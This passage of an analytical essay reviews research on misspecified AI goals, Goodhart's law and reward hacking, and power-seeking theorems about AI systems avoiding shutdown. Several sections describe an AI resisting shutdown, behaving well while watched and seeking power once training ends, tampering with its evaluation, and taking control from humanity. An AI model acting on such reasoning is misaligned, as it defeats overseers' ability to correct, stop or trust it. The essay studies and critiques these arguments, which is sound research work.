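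Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask what would happen if people tried no harder to bring about the best outcomes than they do today. A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that good futures are unlikely just because few possible futures are good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

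The same is true of an AI whose developers have tried to give it human values. In the five-factor model, if training raised the average of each factor from 0.5 to 0.95 and the factors remained independent, the average value of the future would be about 0.77. With fifty factors, it would be about 0.08. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether multiplying them is the right model.

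## Why would optimising for the wrong goal push the world out of the acceptable region?

An optimiser searches for the state that scores highest by its goal, so whether it pushes the world out of the acceptable region depends on where that state lies. If most goals had their best states inside the region, the world would usually end up there even if the region were tiny.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts acting at random with skilfully pursuing a random goal. A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that tries to maximise the scores an untrained network gives to camera images would be dangerous because it is competent. It would do everything it could to bring about whatever the network happens to score highly, and the result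 might look nothing like the world we know.

Nobody sets out to build an AI with a random goal, so a more realistic mistake is to give an AI a goal that covers only part of what people want.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often set the others to extreme values. Changing a variable that isn't in the objective carries no penalty, so the system will change it by any amount for the smallest gain in something that counts. This happens only when changing the variable helps with the objective. A delivery robot whose only goal is speed would make any amount of noise to save one more second, but it would have no reason to change its colour, because that wouldn't make it faster.

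In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about optimising for the wrong goal. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as health or free time, and humans prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A robot optimises a proxy goal that counts only some of the attributes.

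If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score.

This may not be so bad if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is worse than any level of utility *u* we choose, however low:

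1. The feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on *u* and on the proxy.

Among the feasible states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of these states is compact. From that state, the robot can give up some of the omitted attribute for more of one that the proxy includes, which raises its score. The new state can't be in the set, because its score is higher than any in the set. A robot whose score keeps approaching the highest possible level will therefore eventually leave the set and stay out.

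Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises it, the designer's utility, which is the total of all four, rises at first, then levels off and falls. The size of the loss depends on how low diversity and well-being can go. The best possible balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If nothing can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The total of about 14.1 is 71 per cent of the best, a substantial loss but far from a catastrophe.

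### Three goods and a budget

A simpler example shows when leaving something out of an AI's goal is disastrous. Suppose three goods share a budget of 3, and the AI's goal counts only two of them and values those two equally. The AI will move resources from the third good to the other two until the third has nothing. The table shows how the world's value changes as this happens, under two views of what people care about. Under both views, the best division gives each good 1.

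| Omitted good | Each of the other two | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.72 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 2.55 | −3.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.4995 | 2.48 | −6.10 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.45 | falls without limit |

With square roots, the final state is worth about 82 per cent of the best one, because having more of the other two goods makes up for most of the loss. With logarithms, value falls without limit as the omitted good goes to zero, and no amount of the other two can make up for that. The AI makes the same mistake in both cases, but the damage depends on whether the goods can replace one another. If people cared only about the total, the AI's choice would do no harm.

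In the narrow version of the argument, the omitted good might be breathable air, which nothing else can replace. In the broad version, it's less clear whether the omitted good would typically be replaceable. People can probably accept less of some things they value in return for more of others, but perhaps nothing could make up for the absence of conscious beings.

An incomplete goal can also be useful for a while. Suppose the AI starts with 0.5 of each of the two goods it counts and 2 of the one it doesn't. If the world's value is the sum of the square roots of these amounts, it starts at 2.83. As the AI shifts resources to the goods it counts, the value rises to 3 and then falls to 2.45. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that the goal was a good one.

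Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that a higher proxy score would always mean higher utility. But this is hard when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, humans could regularly update the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for humans to react. In their model, the two remedies together eventually lead to the best possible state. Updating the proxy also requires the robot to let humans change it, which step 1 of the argument rules out for an AI that humans cannot stop.

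### A goal that leaves nothing out

Developers who train an AI on examples don't write a list of attributes, so they may be less likely to leave one out entirely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include everything people value but trade those things off differently than people would. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. A proxy can increase with both and still lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

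They prove that this can happen whenever such a state is efficient, meaning that no attribute could increase without another decreasing. The AI in the previous section that gave everything to one of ten values had reached an efficient state.

The previous section showed that if an AI's score for every state is within ε of ours, the state it chooses scores at most 2ε below the best state on our scale. Cross and colleagues examine what happens if the scores are close in almost every state instead. In their model, training guarantees that the AI and humans differ by more than a small tolerance in only a small share of cases. However strict the guarantee, some AI that satisfies it would still make the world as bad as possible if it optimised hard enough. They construct one by adding a thin spike to the human scores at the worst state. The spike is narrow enough that testing is unlikely to reveal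 it, but an optimiser that searches everywhere will find it.

The larger the acceptable region, the more states an AI must score differently from humans to be certain of bringing about the worst outcome. Suppose there are finitely many states and humans give 10 per cent of them the highest possible score. The AI must score every one of these perfect states lower than humans do, or else it might choose one, and it must also score a terrible state higher. It must therefore differ from humans on more than 10 per cent of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score can be enough.

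These results show only that disastrous proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say their spiked proxy isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with humanity when the guarantee is strict. How likely training is to produce a disastrous proxy depends on the probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't include.

### How much does a safe goal need to specify?

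Marklund and colleagues do assume a distribution, which lets them work out how much information a safe goal would need. Their results concern fixed goals that score outcomes, as opposed to goals that score the AI's actions directly. In the simplest version, each outcome is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others. Only a fraction *a* of outcomes turn out to be possible, and designers have to set the goal without knowing which. For the AI to reach a safe outcome at least half the time, its goal must contain at least

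(1/*a*) × ½ log₂[1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))]

bits of information about what people want.

If one outcome in a million is possible and one in a thousand is safe, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If only one in a billion is safe, the minimum is about 14 million bits, or under two megabytes. Making the acceptable region a million times smaller raises the minimum only about 3.5 times, so a modest amount of information can pick out a very small target.

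Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they count each complete history of requests, data and logs as an outcome. Specifying one safe history might take terabytes, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones turned out to be impossible.

But this relies heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about similar outcomes. Human values don't fit this assumption, because a rule like "keep people alive" applies to an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain very large even if outcomes with the same value were grouped into clusters, because a whole cluster may be about as hard to reach as any one of its members. This seems doubtful for broad clusters.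 A capable AI could almost always find some way to keep people alive, even if it couldn't bring about a given history in which they live.

### When does a good proxy stop being good?

*Goodhart's law* is the general idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which it happens:

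- **Regressional:** a high score partly reflects luck or error, so the top-scoring option is usually less good than its score suggests.
- **Extremal:** the breakdown at extreme values that the previous section described.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of software tests. Careful programmers write more of them, but an AI can write tests without doing the careful work that usually goes with them.
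- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims learns what the proxy rewards and exploits it.

The extremal form could connect the number of world states to an optimiser's behaviour. As Carlsmith describes it, a slightly wrong goal may agree with the true one in a small search space, but a strong optimiser searches a much larger space. If the two goals no longer agree there, we can't infer anything about a state's true value from its having the highest score under the wrong goal. We should then expect the chosen state to be worth about as much as a random one, which is very unlikely to be acceptable.

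Whether the agreement disappears depends on how the errors in the proxy are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if enormous values are rare but not extremely rare, and *light-tailed* if the chance of a value falls very quickly as the value grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times more than the average, while height is light-tailed.

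If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, nearly all very high scores come from a huge error. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average across all options. Carlsmith describes this case. But if the error is independent and light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, stronger optimisation keeps producing better results.

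In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example of the second kind, in which true value and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. At high scores, each extra point on the proxy comes with about 0.8 points more true value. Yet as the threshold for accepting an option rises, the correlation between the proxy and true value among the options that pass falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. The best-scoring options may still be very good, so a vanishing correlation doesn't by itself show that strong optimisation is useless.

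Heavy tails can also be harmless. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if true value has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score is more likely to reflect an excellent option than a large error, so optimisation stays useful.

These results can change if error and true value are dependent. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that occurs only when true value is close to average. The highest scores then come from mediocre options, and true value stops improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse example, in which the largest errors occur where true value is lowest. With one choice of their parameters, average true value falls as the inverse square of the score the optimiser requires, so requiring a score ten times as high makes the result only about a hundredth as good.

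A restricted search can also hide a flaw in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives two ordinary answers to a question 49 per cent of the time each, and a third answer, which exploits such a flaw, 2 per cent of the time. Among the model's usual answers, those with higher rewards tend to be better, but the third answer has the highest reward of all. If a developer samples one answer, the chance of getting the third is 2 per cent. If the developer uses the same reward but samples ten answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the chance rises to 18 per cent, and with a hundred samples it is 87 per cent.

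### What happens in experiments

Researchers can measure this effect in language models. To train a model on human feedback, developers usually ask people to compare answers, train a *reward model* to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In experiments that measure the effect, researchers often replace human judgement with a larger "gold" reward model. They train smaller proxy models to imitate it, then optimise against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

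In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowered the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found the same risk with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measure optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Beyond a certain amount of optimisation, performance can level off or get worse. Their formula for performance, which accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

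Better judges may help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger judges and larger models under training were both associated with higher gold scores across 16 combinations. The evidence is limited because there were few combinations and no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using the scores that two open models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for texts with huge rewards also found none. The worst kind of failure didn't appear in these models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

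This seems to conflict with the finding that too much optimisation lowers the gold score, because independent light-tailed errors should be harmless. Kwa and colleagues think the score probably falls because the errors aren't independent of quality. A text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes long-winded answers, flattery and tampering with the evaluation to the same gap between the reward and what developers want.

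The experiments show that proxies can fail under strong optimisation, but not how far true value would fall if an AI could search every available future. The trained models usually stay fairly close to the originals, and the gold score measures the quality of text, so a drop in it is very different from a world that humans couldn't survive in.

### Could an AI optimise less?

If harm comes from optimising too hard, one solution is to build AI systems that stop optimising early. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a set of possible actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best action.

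This limits the risk from a bad proxy, because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was at the start, however wrong the proxy is. If one action in a million is disastrous and *q* is 1 per cent, the chance of disaster in any one decision is at most 1 in 10,000. The limit *P* ≤ *k* × *s* in the first section has the same form, but here the small share is of disastrous actions, so the limit keeps the risk low. In the example with three answers, a quantilizer that picked from the top half would choose the flawed answer only 4 per cent of the time.

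The protection depends on the starting set of actions. If they are ones people would ordinarily take, few should be disastrous, but if they are random rearrangements of matter, most might be. The risk also builds up over many decisions. If each decision has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is about 63 per cent.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call *Goldilocks' law*. Some goal and some moderate level of optimisation will do better than acting with no information, however little designers can tell an AI about what they want, provided that some uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from the original one. But Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty, based on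 KL divergence, can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. If a model slightly increases how often it produces an answer with a huge reward, it can raise its average reward enormously while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer avoids this particular problem because it limits how much more likely each action can become.

Telling an AI to settle for "good enough" isn't necessarily safe either. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI that picks at random among all options above a threshold might still get no benefit from its goal if the threshold is high and the errors are heavy-tailed.

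It is harder to say whether capable systems would stay mild. People want superintelligent AI largely because it could do things that humans don't know how to do, and a quantilizer that imitates human actions would rarely do those things. Its developers would have a reason to lower *q* or choose a starting set of bolder actions, especially if a competitor had already done so. A mild AI might also build a stronger optimiser, since people build AI systems and doing so may therefore be among its options.

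A capable AI doesn't have to optimise as hard as it can. The orthogonality thesis allows for a very intelligent AI whose goals include a limit on its own effort. But its developers or the AI itself would probably remove that limit if they had a strong enough reason to.

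## Would an AI with almost any goal seek resources and control?

Calculating the digits of pi has nothing to do with people, so the argument needs a reason to expect that an AI with this goal would harm them. As with the AI that wants 32 paperclips, the effect on people depends on the means the AI chooses. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. If using these means brings an AI into conflict with humans, we could expect the conflict without knowing its final goal.

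Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, and Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't make them if it is destroyed. It also has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to dislike them. More resources, more information and better reasoning would help it too. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means, because they raise the chance of achieving many different goals in many situations. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney treats many, if not all, of these means as ways of gaining or keeping power.

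Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled the idea formally in 2015. As Tarsney describes it, their model divides the world into separate regions, and an agent decides at each step how to distribute its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources it yields. Suppose that an AI has a goal that concerns only one region, and that people live in another. If resources from the people's region would help the AI achieve its goal, it has a reason to take them unless doing so would use up more than it gains. Tarsney objects that a model with such specific rules can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

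### How often is it best to stay switched on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states and the actions an agent can take in each. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, though later rewards may count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward.

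"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could collect from there, across many possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. An agent in a high-power state could do well at many different goals, much as money helps people with very different plans.

Suppose an AI has to choose between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it can move to any of three other states and remain there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the AI has to stay on to get the highest reward. Any four different numbers would give the same result, because only their order matters. If each reward is instead a random number between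 0 and 1, we can measure an option's power as the average of the highest reward it makes available. Shutting down has a power of 1/2 because it leads to only one state, while staying on has a power of 3/4 because the AI can choose the best of three.

Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour keeping options open. They take a reward function and count its permutations, the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose the options that one action leads to include a copy of the options that another action leads to. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. They conclude that, for an agent that maximises its average reward in the long run, most permutations make it optimal to avoid shutdown, provided that the agent could settle in at least two other states.

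The video game Pac-Man illustrates this. If Pac-Man goes left at a certain point, a ghost kills him, and if he goes any other way, he can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes make survival the best choice, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

However, an agent doesn't always do best by taking the most powerful option. In another of their examples, a detour leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, while a direct route leads to one from which it can reach only two of them. With random rewards, the first position has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the direct route is best whenever the best end state is one of the two it leads to, which happens two times out of three.

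Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every permutation equally, even though designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some permutations more likely than others. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

### Dreamland

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the answer depends heavily on how we describe the AI's options. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

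Suppose nine resting states replace shutdown in the example with four end states. There are now 12 end states, and a resting state is best in 9 out of every 12 orderings. By the reasoning that led us to expect the AI to avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to go to sleep. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two unattractive replies. If they accept the result, then the danger is easy to fix by giving AI systems a Dreamland and telling them about it. If they say that a sophisticated AI would value the resting states about equally because they are so similar, then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states. In the original example, too, the AI might have valued shutdown more or less than every other state, however many there were.

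The second reply seems right. If the AI values all nine resting states equally, they count as one option, and resting is best only a quarter of the time. If it also values the three active states equally, only two options remain, and resting is best half the time. Resting can therefore be best 75, 25 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on which differences between states matter to the AI.

A defender could say that the active states differ in more important ways. An AI that stays on could cure diseases, make paperclips or build telescopes, and many goals would distinguish between these outcomes, while few would distinguish between counting sheep and counting goats. This is plausible for the goals developers have in mind when they build useful systems. But it assumes something about which goals an AI is likely to have, and counting states was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

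Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that want to disempower humanity. An AI might resist shutdown so that it can go on saving whales. The objection is fair if the theorem is used as evidence of hostile aims. But the theorem matters more for step 1 of the argument, that humans cannot stop the AI, because an AI that resists shutdown is harder to stop whatever its aims.

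### Power as a wider choice

Tarsney defends a version of instrumental convergence that doesn't rely on rewards adding up over time. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy for making these choices gives the agent some probability of reaching each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

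He then considers an agent with random goals that always maximises its expected score. "Random" means that the agent is as likely to favour one outcome as any other, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be useless for its goal. If an option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that any outcome could become a little more likely at the expense of any other, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

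Survival usually extends the range in this way. Suppose the world has three possible futures, which are equally likely if humans switch an AI off. If the AI resists and succeeds, it can choose among them, and if it fails, it gets the one it ranks lowest. An AI that scores the three futures at 1, 0.5 and 0 would expect a score of 0.5 if it let humans switch it off, so it would resist if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. The threshold varies with the scores, but any AI that isn't indifferent between the three futures would resist if that chance were above two-thirds.

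As in the earlier takeover example, the AI would need to be much more confident of success if humans would probably bring about a future it likes anyway. Almost every goal gives an AI some reason to stay switched on, but that reason can be too weak to justify a small risk.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as if it hadn't learned it, so such learning never takes options away. He is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because the claim that they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

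These results seem close to trivial. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, makes a similar complaint. He says that if we define power as the ability to achieve your ends without incurring costs, then it is obviously useful, which makes the claim uninteresting. Tarsney replies that we can still learn something from the results about the costs and risks an agent would accept. But he concedes that real options rarely differ so neatly, because most choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

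He also tries comparing only how many possibilities an agent has, regardless of which outcomes it can bring about, but this works less well. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. A second option lets the agent choose between a 1/3 chance of A with a 1/2 chance of B, and a 1/6 chance of A with a 2/3 chance of B. The chance of C is 1/6 either way. The second option counts as more powerful because it offers a wider choice, but it is better only for agents that prefer B to A. Agents with random goals are equally likely to prefer A or B, so they choose the second option only half the time.

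More generally, Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations we would have to know what an AI wants before we could predict its choice. He thinks predictions are more reliable when an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, if an AI values its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, the power to bring about any outcome it likes with 99 per cent certainty is worth at least 0.99 to it. It would give up that power only for something it valued at least as much.

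This case matters most for the argument, which concerns an AI that humans cannot stop. But most AI systems will never have such an opportunity, and the result does not cover the many smaller choices through which an AI might get one.

### Does getting rid of people keep options open?

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). By Tarsney's account, he accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close some options off, for instance by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. An AI could also value having options without trying to remove every threat to them.

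Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases are likely to involve sequences of decisions, and that his brief discussion of sequences doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. Tarsney's model covers sequences, and an agent in it has a reason to seek a better position for later choices. But the model doesn't include any people, so it can't show whether taking control from humans would improve an AI's position. That depends on what people would do if they kept their power. They might trade with the AI and teach it things, but they might also switch it off or build a rival with different goals.

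### Agents that don't optimise perfectly

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* applies only to agents that always find the best policy, which real systems rarely do in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes this requirement. It considers any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with *n* settings that lead to survival, with no survival setting used twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown. In the example with four end states, *n* is 3, and 18 orderings favour staying on while 6 favour shutdown.

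The agent doesn't have to be rational for this to hold. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Five of the six numbers lead to survival, although the agent isn't pursuing anything. An agent that chooses death for every number isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Whether an AI tends to survive depends heavily on what the settings control. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player first chooses among five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every move except down kills the player. If an AI is rewarded for the move itself, going down is best in only one out of five orderings, so the AI usually dies. If it is rewarded for what is on the screen a thousand steps later, it will usually go down, because surviving lets it reach far more screens. An AI that cares about how it acts, and not only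 about what happens later, might therefore have no general tendency to survive. Turner and Tadepalli agree that such an AI seems less worrying but think it would also be less useful.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" predicts that more capable training methods will produce more retargetable systems, meaning ones that can be directed to a wider range of outcomes by changing their rewards. The older algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards placed outside that room could not draw it out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, so developers could use rewards to send it to many different places. By the same reasoning, an AI that can't carry out a complicated plan to stay switched on poses no danger of this kind, whatever its goals are. A more capable AI could carry out such plans, and more of its possible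 goals would then favour them.

### What does training rule out?

Developers choose rewards and examples to encourage some goals and discourage others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the goals that fit an AI's training. They assume that the AI learns a goal and that everything it did in training was the best way to pursue that goal. In their scenario, the AI then faces a situation unlike any it has seen, where it can either shut down or carry on.

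In their model, shutdown gives a reward only once, while the AI can visit some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, it must have a higher reward than each of those other states. Swapping its reward with one of theirs produces a goal under which carrying on is better. The AI never visited any of these states in training, so both goals fit the training equally well. If there are *n* states to swap with, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals that fit the training lead the AI to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

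This answers the objection that the original theorem ignores training, but only by assuming that training provides no information about the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar state that they assume every goal that fits the training is equally likely, and that the AI can't get back from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. If an AI that had learned to accept correction in one setting tended to accept it in others, the swapped goals would be much less likely than the original.

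The result also depends on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that no reward is negative. If every reward were −1, the AI would lose 1 point by shutting down and 1 point at every step if it carried on, so it would prefer to shut down. Their result also treats an AI that settles down to count sheep as avoiding shutdown, so adding a Dreamland would increase the share of goals that lead an AI to avoid shutdown without making any of those goals more dangerous.

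*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many goals give an AI reasons to seek power, and that training would reinforce such goals instead of removing them. If an AI with such a goal expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it would behave well while they were watching, so it would receive high rewards and keep its goal. It would seek power more openly once it noticed that training had ended. This requires the AI to have already acquired a far-reaching, misaligned goal, but it doesn't require all the goals that fit the training to be equally likely.

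Turner no longer thinks the theorems show much about trained AI systems. In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli warned that a reward function may poorly describe a trained system's goals. Rewards change a network during training, but the network won't necessarily try to obtain rewards as a result. Turner has since called his two papers on power-seeking examples of irrelevant counting arguments. A mistaken picture of how training with rewards works led him to spend thousands of hours on the theorems, which he regrets. He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, but he objects to using the number of possible goals that favour something to predict what training will probably produce. He still worries, for reasons that don't depend on counting goals, about people deliberately turning AI systems into autonomous agents and giving them large-scale projects.

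### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, an AI might not pursue it, or might not pursue very much of it. Carlsmith claims only that sufficiently strategic agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because it helps them achieve their objectives. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
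- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition goes from the first claim to the second, but the argument for catastrophe requires the third. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them, not only because they expect to fail.

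People have these scruples because of what they value, so the example helps only if an AI values something similar. Thorstad accepts this, but points out that an AI could be misaligned in the usual loose sense without threatening humanity, for example if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two kinds of misalignment that might be serious enough to be a threat. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, an AI may give that harm great weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

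Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one. If there is no limit to how many paperclips it wants, and taking control would let it make a billion more, then taking control would be the better choice by its own values. If it values only the first thousand paperclips, it can gain at most a thousand points from them, which would not make up for the loss. Both kinds of AI could value the first few paperclips equally, so their behaviour on a small scale might not reveal the difference.

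Thorstad sees no good reason to expect misalignment this severe. He grants that developers can reward the wrong thing and that systems can learn unintended goals. But the known examples mostly come from simple systems, and he thinks more capable systems understand instructions and moral reasons much better. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, an AI could understand a moral reason without acting on it.

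His last objection is that an AI acts on the values it has, and the fact that most permutations of those values would make it behave differently doesn't change what it does. He imagines meeting an old lady at a street crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations would make him a criminal of some kind. But he was never close to having those values, and listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

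This is a good objection to predicting a particular AI's behaviour by counting permutations. It is weaker when we don't know what values an AI has, because we then need some view about which values are likely. Thorstad's own view is based on facts about how people acquire values, such as their upbringing. A similar case about AI would have to be based on facts about training. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent AI would need only an imperfect capacity for moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but it is disputed whether training provides even that much.

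### Is extreme power worth the trouble?

Another critic, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, denies that extreme power is useful enough to be worth pursuing. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, he compares extreme power with moderate power. An AI with the goal of curing a disease needs laboratories and money, but controlling the planet might add little to its chances of success. Trying to take control also has drawbacks, and an AI may do better by specialising in its task than by accumulating power it might never use.

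Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two main replies. First, an AI far superior to humans could disempower them easily and with few resources. Second, many useful AI systems may have open-ended goals, with no limit in space or time. A moderate amount of power is enough for someone who wants to have fun tonight, but extra resources would keep being useful to an AI that wants to maximise pleasure without limit. The two also point out that an AI could work on its task directly while gaining power, just as people stay alive mainly by eating and drinking but still see a doctor.

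The reply about costs depends on how capable the AI is, so it is strongest for the AI the argument describes. The reply about open-ended goals is less certain. People want systems that can work on large projects for a long time, but a long project can still have a limited goal. An AI with a limited goal might still seek extra resources if it wants to be as sure as possible of achieving that goal. For example, an AI that has made its 32 paperclips could keep recounting them. But each further check adds less certainty than the last, so a small drawback, or a little concern for the people in the way, would be enough to stop it.

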